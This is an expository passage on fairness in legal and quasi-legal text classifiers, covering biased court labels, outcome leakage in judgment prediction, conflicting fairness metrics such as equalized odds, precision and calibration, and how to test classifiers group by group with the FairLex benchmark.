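Imbalanced inaccuracy is hard to interpret because an altered case has no real sentence of its own, so the model's prediction can only be compared with the sentence the court gave the original defendant. The models usually predicted much harsher sentences than the courts gave, so almost any detail that lowers the predicted sentence will make the model look more accurate.

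The most striking finding, that models with smaller errors had more biased values (p = 0.004), depends on very few models. LFM 40B had by far the largest average error, 111 months, and the fewest biased values. Without it, the correlation between error and bias weakens from −0.70 to −0.42, which could easily arise by chance among 14 models (p ≈ 0.14). Without Phi 4, which had a small error and the most biased values, it drops to −0.18. At temperature 1, which allows more random variation, the correlation across 13 models is −0.16.

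Counting significant effects also penalizes steady models. Suppose two models both add two months when the defendant is foreign. The effect will be obvious in a model whose sentences otherwise barely change, but it may not reach significance in one whose sentences vary randomly by about 20 months. Raising Phi 4's temperature from 0 to 1 cut its number of biased values from 39 to 12, although its average error hardly changed (48 months and 51 months). The extra noise probably made its biases harder to detect rather than making it fairer.

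The results also don't show that users have to accept more bias to get more accuracy. DeepSeek R1-32B had the smallest error of the 15 models, and only two models had fewer biased values, though the sentences it gave were so inconsistent that its bias count may be too low. The average error across the models was about 65 months, so none of them came close to matching the courts.

Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and all were released by early 2025. The newer ones were no less biased than the older ones, but that comparison can't be extended to the much stronger models of late 2026, which might be more or less biased. The study is good evidence that irrelevant details changed these models' sentencing decisions, but weak evidence that accuracy leads to bias.

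### When the outcome depended on who decided

Even without bias against a group, a label can be poor if another judge would have decided the case differently. Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, studied 492,903 US asylum hearings before 441 judges between 1981 and 2013. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 137 features of the case, the court, the judge, the news and the weather. It predicted 82% of outcomes correctly by 2013. Always predicting denial would have been correct about 75% of the time over the whole period.

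The model relied more on trends in other decisions, such as how often the judge granted asylum, than on information about the case. Trends carried 49% of the weight and case information 20%. But some trend features included decisions made after the hearing, because they used a judge's overall average. When Chen and Eagel removed those features, accuracy averaged 79%. Trends then carried 27% of the weight and the judge's characteristics 20%, which together still exceeded the 28% for case information.

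This doesn't prove that the merits hardly mattered, because the data recorded nationality, family size and whether the applicant had a lawyer, but not what the applicant said had happened to them. Predictions based on that data could take little account of the strength of a claim. Female judges granted asylum in 45% of cases and male judges in 30%. Chen and Eagel describe applicants as randomly assigned to judges, which makes differences between cases a less likely explanation for the gap, but courts in different cities may see different nationalities, so some of it could come from geography.

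If two people tell the same story and only one of them is assigned a strict judge, the training data will contain the same story with opposite labels. A text classifier can't get both right. It may also learn to treat groups differently because their judges differed. If most applicants from one country happened to go through a strict court, the classifier could learn to reject applicants of that nationality in every court.

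Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, call a label indeterminate when the result a court would have reached is unknown because the parties settled or nobody appealed. Their experiment uses fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Most of these cases go to a Chamber of seven judges, and a few reach the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges make the final decision. They treat the Grand Chamber's rulings as the truth and compare nine ways of labeling the other cases, such as keeping the Chamber's ruling, discarding the case, keeping only unanimous rulings, or recording a violation if even one judge voted for it.

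The choice of labels changed which model looked best. Results are given as Matthews correlation coefficients, where guessing scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 100. Models trained on Chamber rulings as they stood scored 14 on new Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber rulings scored 0 and 19. The test included just 34 Grand Chamber cases, and the 19 is an average over seven training sets with a standard deviation of 20. These results can't show which labeling method is best, but they do suggest that keeping the court's ruling as the label, which most researchers do by default, affects how models score.

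### When the facts were written after the outcome

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) separates research on predicting court decisions into three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment, for which a keyword search may be enough. Outcome-based categorization means sorting decided cases by result, often using the part of the judgment that sets out the facts. Outcome forecasting, which is what a person deciding whether to sue needs, means predicting a decision from material that existed before the court made it.

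Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 that used suitable data. The rest mostly relied on facts taken from the judgments, which are a poor substitute for what people know before a case is decided. During a case, the two sides give competing accounts and witnesses change their evidence. The judge settles these disputes, then writes down the facts that matter under the legal rules the judge has chosen to apply. In criminal cases, this description may also favor the prosecution.

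Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues measured the difference on human rights cases. Years before it rules, the court often sends the government concerned a summary of the applicant's complaint, along with questions. Medvedeva and colleagues trained models on these summaries and compared them with models trained on the facts in the final judgments of the same cases. These are the macro-F1 scores for one of their models, an encoder that reads each fact separately:

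| Year of ruling | Facts from the judgment | Summary written beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82 | 66 |
| 2017 | 84 | 66 |
| 2018 | 83 | 67 |
| 2019 | 92 | 64 |
| 2020 | 56 | 60 |

In four of the five years, the earlier summaries gave much worse results than the judgments. The researchers looked for an explanation for the exception, 2020, and found none. To check whether judgments were easier to classify because they were longer, they trimmed the facts to the length of the summaries. A simpler model did about as well on the trimmed text, so they concluded that the ruling affects how the court words the facts. That is plausible, but the summaries also contain only the applicant's side, so some of the drop must come from missing information, which trimming doesn't test for.

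Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, searched 33,158 UK Employment Tribunal claims for wording that gives away the result. Their classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases, and a language model marked 200 of them, such as "respondents failed to", as likely to do this. A classifier that used only those 200 phrases beat law PhD students specializing in employment law. The students had the same short inputs as the main models, with case summaries averaging about 80 words, so their task was harder than a lawyer's normally is.

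When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained the main model, its macro-F1 barely fell. They take this as a sign that useful information remains once the giveaways are gone. But many giveaways could easily have remained too, because the list was rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with the language model's sorting only 53% of the time, and a PhD candidate 67%.

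This affects fairness as well as accuracy. Suppose a tribunal disbelieves a claimant because of prejudice against her accent, and the judgment then records that she "failed to establish" her account. A classifier that uses this phrase to predict "loss" is scored as correct. If it does so for every claimant the tribunal disbelieved, its error rates may be low and nearly equal across groups, because the prejudice had already shaped the judgment. The same classifier might do much worse on the claimant's own statement, and the test doesn't show which groups would be most affected. A fairness-accuracy trade-off measured on the facts stated in judgments may therefore disappear or change considerably when an office uses the tool on incoming claims.

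### Finding better labels

The most direct remedy is to have legal experts re-decide a sample of old cases without seeing the original outcome or anything that reveals the person's group. The sample doesn't need to be large. In the invented benefits office, reviewers who reread 100 of group B's 290 rejected claims would find about 31 valid ones, while the same check on group A would find none.

The reviewers need the original claim, because an official's summary may already contain the official's bias. They also need to judge each claim on its merits. Watson and colleagues had an expert label 1,128 claims by reading each judgment and recording who won, which catches mistakes in copying the outcome but not mistakes by the tribunal. Experts will also disagree with each other, so an office should have at least two review each case and publish how often they differ.

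Appeal rulings have more legal authority than a reviewer's opinion, but they exist only for people who appealed. If group B's claimants rarely have lawyers, most of the 90 wrong labels will stay in the record. Statistical methods can give extra weight to appealed cases that resemble those that weren't appealed. As Steging and Zbiegień explain, these methods assume that every case had some chance of going to appeal, which is untrue of the Grand Chamber, and that nothing missing from the data influenced who appealed, which nobody can check. Judges' votes can help identify doubtful labels, since a 4–3 ruling deserves less trust than a unanimous one, although judges who share a prejudice may well be unanimous.

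It is often better to predict something narrower. A reader can check in the file whether a person applied late, but not whether that person deserves protection. In bail cases, a tool trained on past detention decisions learns to copy them. Training it on whether released defendants returned to court would bring its predictions closer to what a judge needs to know, although released defendants aren't a random sample, and nobody can observe what the detained ones would have done. A narrow target also leaves the final judgment to a person, who may be biased as well.

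Many lawyers would object to relabeling on principle, because courts, not engineers, decide what the right outcome was. This objection is serious because the court, unlike the engineer, heard the parties. Some legal theorists also doubt that a hard case has a single right answer. The objection is strongest against corrections made without reviewing individual cases. Sargent and Weber's "fair" judge equalizes rates between groups regardless of whether any particular defendant should have gone free. That may be acceptable for detecting a disparity, but it is a poor basis for rewriting labels.

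The case against correcting recorded decisions is much weaker when qualified lawyers review them. A final judgment binds the parties, but it doesn't oblige anyone to apply its mistakes to thousands of new people. Courts themselves overturn decisions, and many labels in quasi-legal work come from officials with far less authority than a judge. Engineers can't avoid the choice by leaving the record alone, because somebody still has to pick which court, years and stage of a case to train on. Medvedeva and McBride argue that humans should remain responsible for judging, and that principle applies to labels too. An office could report how often each classifier agrees with the record and how often it agrees with a blind expert review. If the two scores favor different classifiers, someone with legal responsibility for the decisions should choose between them.

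## Choosing which group differences to measure

Once an office knows how far it can trust its labels, it can check whether a classifier treats some groups worse than others. The answer depends on what the office compares. Suppose a benefits office has a classifier that reads claims and flags some for fraud investigation, and the labels are correct. Its flags may be equally likely to be correct for two groups of claimants, even though honest people in one group are four times as likely to be flagged as honest people in the other. People have long disagreed about whether that makes the classifier unfair.

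### Five complaints about a classifier

In the formulas below, $Y=1$ means a claim is fraudulent, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the tool flags it, and $a$ and $b$ are two groups of claimants. $P_a(\hat{Y}=1)$ is the share of group *a*'s claims that the tool flags. A vertical bar means "among", so $P_a(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0)$ is the share flagged among group *a*'s honest claims.

The simplest complaint is that the tool flags people from one group more often. Demographic parity rules this out:

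$$P_a(\hat{Y}=1)=P_b(\hat{Y}=1)$$

This measure ignores real differences between claims. Hedden (2021) points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that even a perfectly accurate tool would fail the test if the groups' true rates differed. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the measure well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Some researchers report the ratio between the two groups' rates and apply the US "four-fifths rule", under which the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it often flags harmless practices and misses ones that deserve scrutiny.

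An honest claimant under investigation has a more specific complaint if the tool is more likely to flag her than an equally honest person from another group. Someone whose urgent message the tool overlooks can complain in the same way about false negatives. Equalized odds requires both error rates to match:

$$P_a(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0)=P_b(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0)$$

$$P_a(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1)=P_b(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1)$$

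People can also complain that a flag means less when it falls on one of them. If 80% of the flags on one group are right and only 60% of those on another, a flag on someone in the second group is twice as likely to be wrong, but investigators who don't know this will treat the two alike. Equal precision prevents it:

$$P_a(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1)=P_b(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1)$$

Calibration extends the idea from flags to scores. For every score $s$ that the tool can give, the share of claims that are really fraudulent must be the same in both groups:

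$$P_a(Y=1 \mid S=s)=P_b(Y=1 \mid S=s)$$

A stricter version also requires that share to equal $s$. Under this stricter calibration, an asylum officer could read a fraud score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of fraud, whatever language the applicant spoke.

A Swiss litigant whose case is in Italian may simply say that the tool works badly for people like her. Performance parity compares an overall score, such as macro-F1, which is written here as $F$:

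$$F_a=F_b$$

This is convenient when a task has many categories, such as the articles of the human rights convention, and no single output is the bad one. But it combines all kinds of error in one number.

The last complaint is that the result would have been different if the claimant had been, say, a man. For a text $x$ and a copy $x'$ that differs only in that detail, the counterfactual test requires

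$$f(x)=f(x')$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, showed machine-learning practitioners how three filters for abusive comments handled such swaps. One comment congratulated two fine men, with "young", "gay" or "black" before the last word. A filter that flags only the version with "gay" is reacting to the word, since nothing else has changed.

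One fairness test changes a word that identifies a person's group and checks that the output stays the same. In legal texts, that word may matter to the case. If someone seeks asylum because their country persecutes gay people, changing "gay" to "straight" removes the basis of the claim, so the output should change. Swapping one word also can't test how a tool treats a dialect, which runs through a whole text. A tool that rejected every claim would pass the test because its output would never change.

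The counterfactual test and demographic parity don't require labels, so an office can use them even when nobody trusts the record of past decisions.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

An office might hope to satisfy all of these measures at once, but some simple algebra shows why it usually can't. Take a group with $N$ claims, of which a share $p$ are fraudulent. Let FNR be the false-negative rate, the share of fraudulent claims that the tool misses. The number it correctly flags, TP (true positives), is

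$$TP=Np(1-FNR)$$

Let FP be the number of honest claims it flags. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are right, $TP/(TP+FP)$. Rearranging gives

$$FP=TP\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

The group has $N(1-p)$ honest claims. Dividing FP by that number gives the false-positive rate, FPR:

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

Chouldechova published this equation in a study of tools that predict reoffending. The first fraction is the number of fraudulent claims per honest one. If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate but different values of $p$, their false-positive rates have to differ.

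Suppose the benefits tool has 80% precision and misses 30% of fraudulent claims in both groups. Half of group A's claims are fraudulent and a fifth of group B's. (All of these figures are invented.) For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5%. For group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7, or about 4.4%. With 2,000 claims in each group, the results look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
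| Fraudulent, flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Fraudulent, missed | 300 | 120 |
| Honest, flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Honest, not flagged | 825 | 1,530 |
| Share of claims flagged | 43.8% | 17.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False-negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Accuracy | 76.3% | 90.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 76 | 84 |

Honest people in group A are four times as likely to be investigated as those in the other group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool may have no information about group membership.

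Suppose the office insists on a false-positive rate of 4.4% for group A as well, while keeping precision at 80%. By the formula, the false-negative rate would then be 82.5%, so the tool would miss 825 of group A's 1,000 fraudulent claims. The office could instead raise group B's false-positive rate to 17.5% and keep the number of missed fraudulent claims the same. This would help nobody in group A, and the tool would flag 280 honest people in group B instead of 70, so half of its flags on group B would be wrong.

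Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the predicted trait, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in both groups. Even nearly meeting all three requires being close to one of those cases. A tool that gives yes-or-no flags can also meet the equivalent conditions if it misses some fraud but never flags an honest person. The proof applies to scores from any source, so an office can't avoid the conflict by replacing the tool with human officials.

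The dispute that led to these proofs concerned COMPAS, a tool that gives US defendants a risk score from 1 to 10 based on questionnaires and criminal records, not free text. In 2016 the news site ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reproduces its main figures. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labeled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a higher-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

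Both sides' figures were correct. Police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants. If precision and false-negative rates had been equal, that difference would have made the false-positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants whom police rearrested (28%, against 48% for white defendants).

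### Which measure suits law

Chalkidis and colleagues choose performance parity for their legal benchmark. They reject equalized odds in a footnote, saying that it "often conflicts with the rule of law", but don't explain how. In the appendix, they describe equal odds as giving men and women the same ruling on similar facts, or favorable decisions in equal proportions. The objection is strong against the second description, which is close to demographic parity, because a court required to produce equal proportions would sometimes have to rule against the facts. But equalized odds, as usually defined, compares only people whose cases deserve the same answer.

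Long's argument gives a better version of the objection. When a calibrated tool applies the same threshold to everyone, groups with different true rates will normally have different false-positive rates. To equalize the false-positive rates without better information, the office has to use a different threshold for each group. It would then investigate a claim from group B while ignoring an equally suspicious claim from group A. A court that is supposed to treat like cases alike would find that hard to defend.

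In the worked example, performance parity correctly shows a difference, since macro-F1 is 76 for group A and 84 for group B, but it doesn't show that the burden falls on honest claimants. It can also miss a serious disparity altogether. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) describes a hypothetical parole tool that scores 100 people in each of two groups. Its accuracy is 74% for one group and 73% for the other, and its macro-F1 works out at 67 and 68. Reporting only macro-F1 would make the tool look fair, even though it wrongly labels as high risk 20 of the 34 people in the first group who would not reoffend, and only 5 of the 62 in the second.

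Hellman argues that precision is relevant to what we should believe about a person, but that fairness mostly concerns how we act. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because the consequences of a mistake differ. Hellman therefore looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives. If a tool accepts many false positives to avoid false negatives in one group but does the opposite in another, using it may mean valuing the two groups' interests differently.

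A difficulty with this measure is that its result in the worked example depends on using error rates rather than numbers of errors. Hellman defines it as the false-positive rate divided by the false-negative rate, which gives 0.58 for group A and 0.15 for group B, a large disparity. But Blackstone's maxim, which Hellman uses to motivate the measure, is about numbers of people. The tool flags 175 honest people and misses 300 fraudulent claims in group A, and the figures for group B are 70 and 120. Both ratios are 0.58, so by this count the tool strikes the same balance for both groups.

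Hellman accepts that a gap in this ratio doesn't prove unfairness, because different true rates alone can produce one. She treats it as a reason to investigate, starting with whether the recorded rates are accurate. Arrest figures, for instance, partly reflect where police patrol. Suppose investigators had wrongly recorded 200 honest claims from group A as fraud, and the tool had flagged all of them. The true false-positive rate for group A would then be 31%, not 17.5%, and its precision would be 57%, so precision would no longer be equal between the groups.

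A second reason to investigate is that accurate data may reflect an earlier wrong. Hellman's example is a parole board that counts childhood abuse against prisoners because such abuse predicts reoffending. In a benefits office, a tool might treat gaps in a claimant's work history as a warning sign when employers caused those gaps by refusing to hire her because of her ethnicity.

Long goes further and denies that unequal false-positive rates measure unfairness. He imagines a teacher grading two sections, one with 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the other with the numbers reversed. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. Two of the 20 A papers in the first section wrongly get a B, compared with four of the 10 in the second, so the false-positive rates are 10% and 40%. Long argues that a student in the second section who wrongly gets a B can legitimately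 complain about the grade, but not about unfairness to the section, because the same paper would presumably have received the same grade in either one.

He also considers what would happen if a high risk score brought a cash payment instead of detention. Equalizing false-positive rates would require a stricter threshold for the group with the higher true rate, making the payment harder for that group to get. The same reasoning applies to tools that offer help. If the 50% and 20% in the worked example were shares of urgent messages, equalizing false-positive rates could mean flagging fewer messages from the group in greater need.

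Hedden tests the measures on an even simpler case. Everyone in two rooms gets a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and a predictor reads the label. It predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%, which seems perfectly fair. In the first room, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In the second, ten have coins with a 60% chance and ten have coins with a 40% chance. Half the coins in each room are expected to land heads, but the predictor's expected error rates differ. Its false-positive rate is 30% in the first room and 40% in the second, its false-negative rate is 10% and 40%, and its precision is 75% and 60%. These gaps arise because the chances in the first room are further from 50%. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and the example counts against all but calibration as requirements of fairness, though he allows that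 violations of the others may be evidence of unfairness.

On Hedden's view, equal precision wouldn't show that the benefits office's tool is fair either. The office would also need the scores behind the flags. If flagged claims had an average score of 0.9 in group A and 0.8 in group B, the tool would overstate the risk in group A, because only 80% of the flags are correct in both groups.

But calibration alone is a weak safeguard. A tool that ignored the claims and gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 0.4, it would flag all 1,000 honest people in group A and none in group B. Long agrees that calibration isn't enough, since a procedure can be calibrated and still be needlessly inaccurate. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts calibration is even necessary, arguing that in ordinary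 hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

The examples of papers and coins also leave out how a person's language, schooling and access to a lawyer change the words in a legal text, whereas moving a coin to another room doesn't change its label. A classifier may flag an honest claimant because she wrote in her second language, when the same facts in a native speaker's words might have passed. If so, she does have a reason to wish she belonged to the other group. Hedden acknowledges that real groups, unlike his rooms, affect people's features. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a broader reply to Hedden, that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

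The philosophers Lazar and Stone offer a more practical standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its accuracy for that group could be improved without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. On this view, the 76% accuracy for group A is a problem only if the office could raise it in this way, so the office needs to find out whether it can.

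For a tool that triggers action against people, it seems best to apply one threshold, check calibration, and treat a gap in false-positive rates as a warning that someone must explain. Equal rates shouldn't be the target, because the office could reach them by harming more people in group B. But the gap can mean unequal harm to innocent people. Chouldechova shows that if every high-risk label brings the same extra penalty, the difference in average penalty between innocent people in two groups is that penalty times the gap in false-positive rates. If each flag stops payments for 30 days, honest claimants lose an average of 5.3 days of benefit in group A and 1.3 in group B.

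If the gap remains after the labels and wording have been checked, the office can still reduce the harm by continuing payments until a person has reviewed the flag. This fits Hedden's advice that changing how people act on predictions may work better than changing the predictions.

### Which groups to compare

Anti-discrimination law provides a starting list, usually including sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. Chalkidis and colleagues add groups defined by region, such as by the court that handled a case, and by area of law. They also mention the legal status of the parties, since a tool might work better for companies than for individuals.

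When evaluating a text classifier, groups whose texts read differently, such as people who rely on translators, need at least as much attention as legally protected groups. Speakers of some dialects greet friends with what looks like an insult, and a comment filter trained mostly on posts in other dialects may remove the greeting. Lawyers usually address the legal test directly when they draft a statement, while someone writing alone may not mention the decisive fact until several pages in. People without lawyers also find it harder to appeal, so a gap that affects them deserves attention whether or not any law protects them.

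The office must also decide whether it is grouping texts or people. Ashktorab and colleagues grouped comments by searching for words such as "lesbian" or "deaf", which shows how a filter treats posts that mention those groups. But a deaf person's posts may never use the word "deaf". To study authors, the office needs information about them, and guessing it from the text is unreliable. For human rights cases, Chalkidis and colleagues inferred applicants' gender from pronouns and other gendered words. They used only two categories, a simplification they call inappropriate for real applications.

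Checking one trait at a time can completely miss differences between groups defined by two traits. Suppose a tool's false-positive rate is 5% for men writing in their first language and 15% for men writing in their second, and the reverse for women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 10% for men, for women, for first-language writers and for second-language writers. But women writing in their first language are three times as likely to be falsely flagged as men writing in theirs.

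The number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Two sexes, three age bands, four languages and the presence or absence of a lawyer make 48 groups. A test with 1,000 honest claims would average about 21 per group, so a single false flag would move a group's rate by almost five points. Perfect equality across every possible group is unachievable anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu (2025) argues that only a perfectly accurate tool could be calibrated for all the groups to which people belong. An office should therefore test the combinations it has specific reason to worry about, and collect more cases for them.

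Evaluators should choose the groups and measures before they see any results. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, the 24 practitioners had to choose one of three filters, and the kind of measure they saw on the screen affected which filter they considered fair. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, a study of human rights cases, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) decided in advance that a method would have to narrow the gap in positive predictions by at least five percentage points to count as a meaningful improvement. They also reported equalized odds, because a model can satisfy demographic parity and still have unequal error rates.

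### When a gap between areas of law is an injustice

Differences between areas of law are harder to interpret because the cases differ. The FairLex models did better on Swiss criminal appeals than on public-law appeals, although public law supplied more of the training cases. Chalkidis and colleagues relay one possible explanation, that Swiss criminal case law is more uniform and has fewer unusual judgments, which makes its outcomes easier to predict. If so, the models did worse on public-law appeals because those are harder to predict, and someone with such an appeal can't say that the tool treated her worse than a person with a similar case.

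A panel of lawyers could test the explanation by classifying a sample from each area using the same texts. If they also do worse on public law, the cases are probably harder or the texts leave out something important. If they do equally well on both, the tool or its training data is more likely to be at fault. Public-law outcomes may also be hard to predict because judges decide similar cases differently. The classifier's errors would then reflect the court's injustice to litigants rather than a fault in the classifier.

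An office that relies on the tool equally in both areas can treat people unfairly even if the gap in accuracy exists because one area is harder to classify. People with public-law cases would bear more errors for no good reason, so the office should limit the tool to the areas where it works. The gap is more serious when most people with cases in one area belong to the same group. A tool that handles tax cases well and asylum cases badly works badly for foreign nationals, whatever the reason.

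A gap between groups can also appear because their mix of cases differs. Suppose a tool is 90% accurate on criminal cases and 70% accurate on public-law cases, whatever language the documents are in. If 80% of French-language cases and 20% of German-language cases concern public law, overall accuracy will be 74% in French and 86% in German. Retraining the tool on more French would probably not help, because it is equally accurate in both languages within each area of law. El Kacemi and colleagues measure fairness separately for each Convention article to find disparities limited to particular articles. The drawback is again that some samples are small. Their test set has 299 cases under Article 6, the right to a fair trial, but only five under Article 9, which protects freedom of religion.

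### A first measure for each task

The first measure to check is usually the measure of the most harmful error, but it should seldom be the only one. The table assumes that someone acts on the output, and a different use could change which measure should come first.

| Task | Most harmful error | First measure to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting guilt in criminal cases | Calling an innocent person guilty | False-positive rate |
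| Flagging benefit claims for investigation | Flagging an honest claim | False-positive rate |
| Finding urgent messages from claimants | Missing someone in danger | False-negative rate |
| Matching asylum statements to detect fraud | Flagging a genuine applicant | False-positive rate, by language and legal representation |
| Predicting asylum decisions | Predicting refusal for a genuine claim | Share of genuine claims with a predicted refusal |
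| Giving judges a risk score | Overstating one group's risk | Calibration |
| Removing posts that break a rule | Removing a permitted post | False-positive rate by dialect, then a counterfactual test |
| Predicting human rights violations | Overlooking a real violation | False-negative rate for each Convention article |
| Sorting court opinions by subject | Hiding relevant cases from a researcher | Macro-F1 (performance parity) |
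| Offering legal advice when no reliable labels show who needs it | Passing over a group | Demographic parity |

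## Testing a classifier group by group

Once an office has chosen its groups and measures, it can test the classifier in six steps:

1. Find out which group each person belongs to.
2. Train on older cases and test on newer ones.
3. Score each group separately.
4. Work out how far each score could be off by chance.
5. Train the model several times and repeat the test.
6. Look for the cause of any gap that remains.

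### Setting up the test

The best way to learn someone's group is to ask them, ideally on a voluntary form that caseworkers never see. Case files often record the language of a claim and whether the claimant had a lawyer. Without such information, testers have to infer the group from the text. El Kacemi and colleagues used keywords. For FairLex, Chalkidis and colleagues inferred applicants' gender from gendered words and their age from any birth year in the facts. Among the 9,000 human rights cases in the training data, they could not identify a gender in 3,306 or an age in 2,794. They left such cases out of the group scores, so a fault that mainly affected those applicants would not show up.

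Wrong guesses tend to make a gap look smaller than it is. Take two groups of the same size, for which the classifier's error rates are $a$ and $b$. If testers put a share $m$ of each group into the other by mistake, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's errors, the measured gap is

$$[(1-m)a+mb]-[(1-m)b+ma]=(1-2m)(a-b)$$

With one person in ten in the wrong group, a true gap of 20 points looks like 16.

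The test cases should be more recent than the training cases, because the office will use the classifier on new claims. Chalkidis and colleagues split all four of their collections by date. A random split usually makes the test too easy. It can put one claim from a family in the training data and another in the test, and the classifier may get the second right just by recognizing the story.

### How far a score can be off by chance

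If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ test cases right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 cases and 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 57%. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 cases. The gap between two groups' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores can be off. With 200 cases in each group, the margin on the gap is about 10 points.

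$n$ counts only the cases relevant to the error rate, which for a false-negative rate on urgent messages are the urgent ones. The invented benefits office had just ten urgent messages from second-language writers, and its tool missed six of them. The formula is unreliable for so few cases, but a method suited to small samples gives a range of 31% to 83% for the true rate.

Macro-F1 has no such simple formula, so testers usually resample the test cases, a method called the bootstrap. They draw cases at random, putting each one back, until they have as many as in the original test. Then they recalculate each group's score, repeat the process a thousand times or more, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If some claimants sent several messages, testers should draw claimants rather than messages, because one person's messages resemble each other.

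Macro-F1 can be very unstable in small groups. Suppose a group has only two cases under one of ten human rights articles. If the classifier finds one of them instead of neither, with no false positives, that article's F1 rises from 0 to 67. That single case raises the group's macro-F1 by almost 7 points, as much as the margin of error in the earlier example.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an office makes 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

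All these margins describe one trained model, but training also involves chance. The program starts some of the model's parameters at random values and shuffles the order of the cases, so two models trained on the same data will make different errors. Testers therefore train the model five or more times and compare the results. Since the office will use only one of these models, and an average over five could hide a bad one, it also needs the group scores for the model it will use.

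### FairLex's baseline

FairLex covers four collections of court documents in English, German, French, Italian and Chinese. Besides the Swiss appeals, it has about 11,000 human rights cases, for which a model predicts the articles violated, and 9,262 US Supreme Court opinions, which the model sorts by issue area. The fourth collection is about 100,000 Chinese criminal cases. The model uses the facts of each case to predict which of six bands the prison sentence fell into, from no prison time to more than ten years.

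Chalkidis and colleagues compared groups defined by ten attributes, such as the applicant's gender or the language of the case. Their baseline was a small encoder with standard training, which minimizes the average error over all cases and ignores groups. They trained it five times and averaged the scores.

The largest gap was in Switzerland, where macro-F1 was 83.4 for criminal appeals and 56.9 for public-law appeals. In the human rights data, macro-F1 was 70.2 for cases against Central and Eastern European states and 48.7 for cases against all others. A tool with these scores would work worse for someone bringing a case against France than for someone bringing one against Romania. The score was 46.2 for cases brought by applicants aged 35 or under, compared with 59.7 for the middle age group. Gaps were much smaller elsewhere, and the scores for men and women in the Chinese data were nearly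 identical.

Some figures in the paper's text are wrong. The text reports a gap of 16.2 points between male and female applicants, but the main results table shows a gap of 6.2 (54.4 for men and 60.6 for women). The text also attributes the scores of courts in Beijing and Sichuan to two Swiss regions. The 21.5-point gap between states is doubtful too, because a later table comparing training methods implies a gap of 16.6 points for the same standard training.

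### Looking for causes

A shortage of training cases from a group does not reliably explain a low score for that group. Chalkidis and colleagues found that the smallest group did worst on only four of the ten attributes: respondent state, applicant's age, Swiss language and Swiss region. In the US data, cases against facilities made up 3% of the training cases with a known type of respondent, yet their score of 80.7 was close to the best.

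A second possible cause is change over time. If courts used to reject most of a group's appeals but now approve many of them, a model trained on the older cases will expect too many rejections. Chalkidis and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $q_k$ be the share of a group's training cases with label $k$, and $r_k$ the share of its test cases:

$$D=\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{r_k}$$

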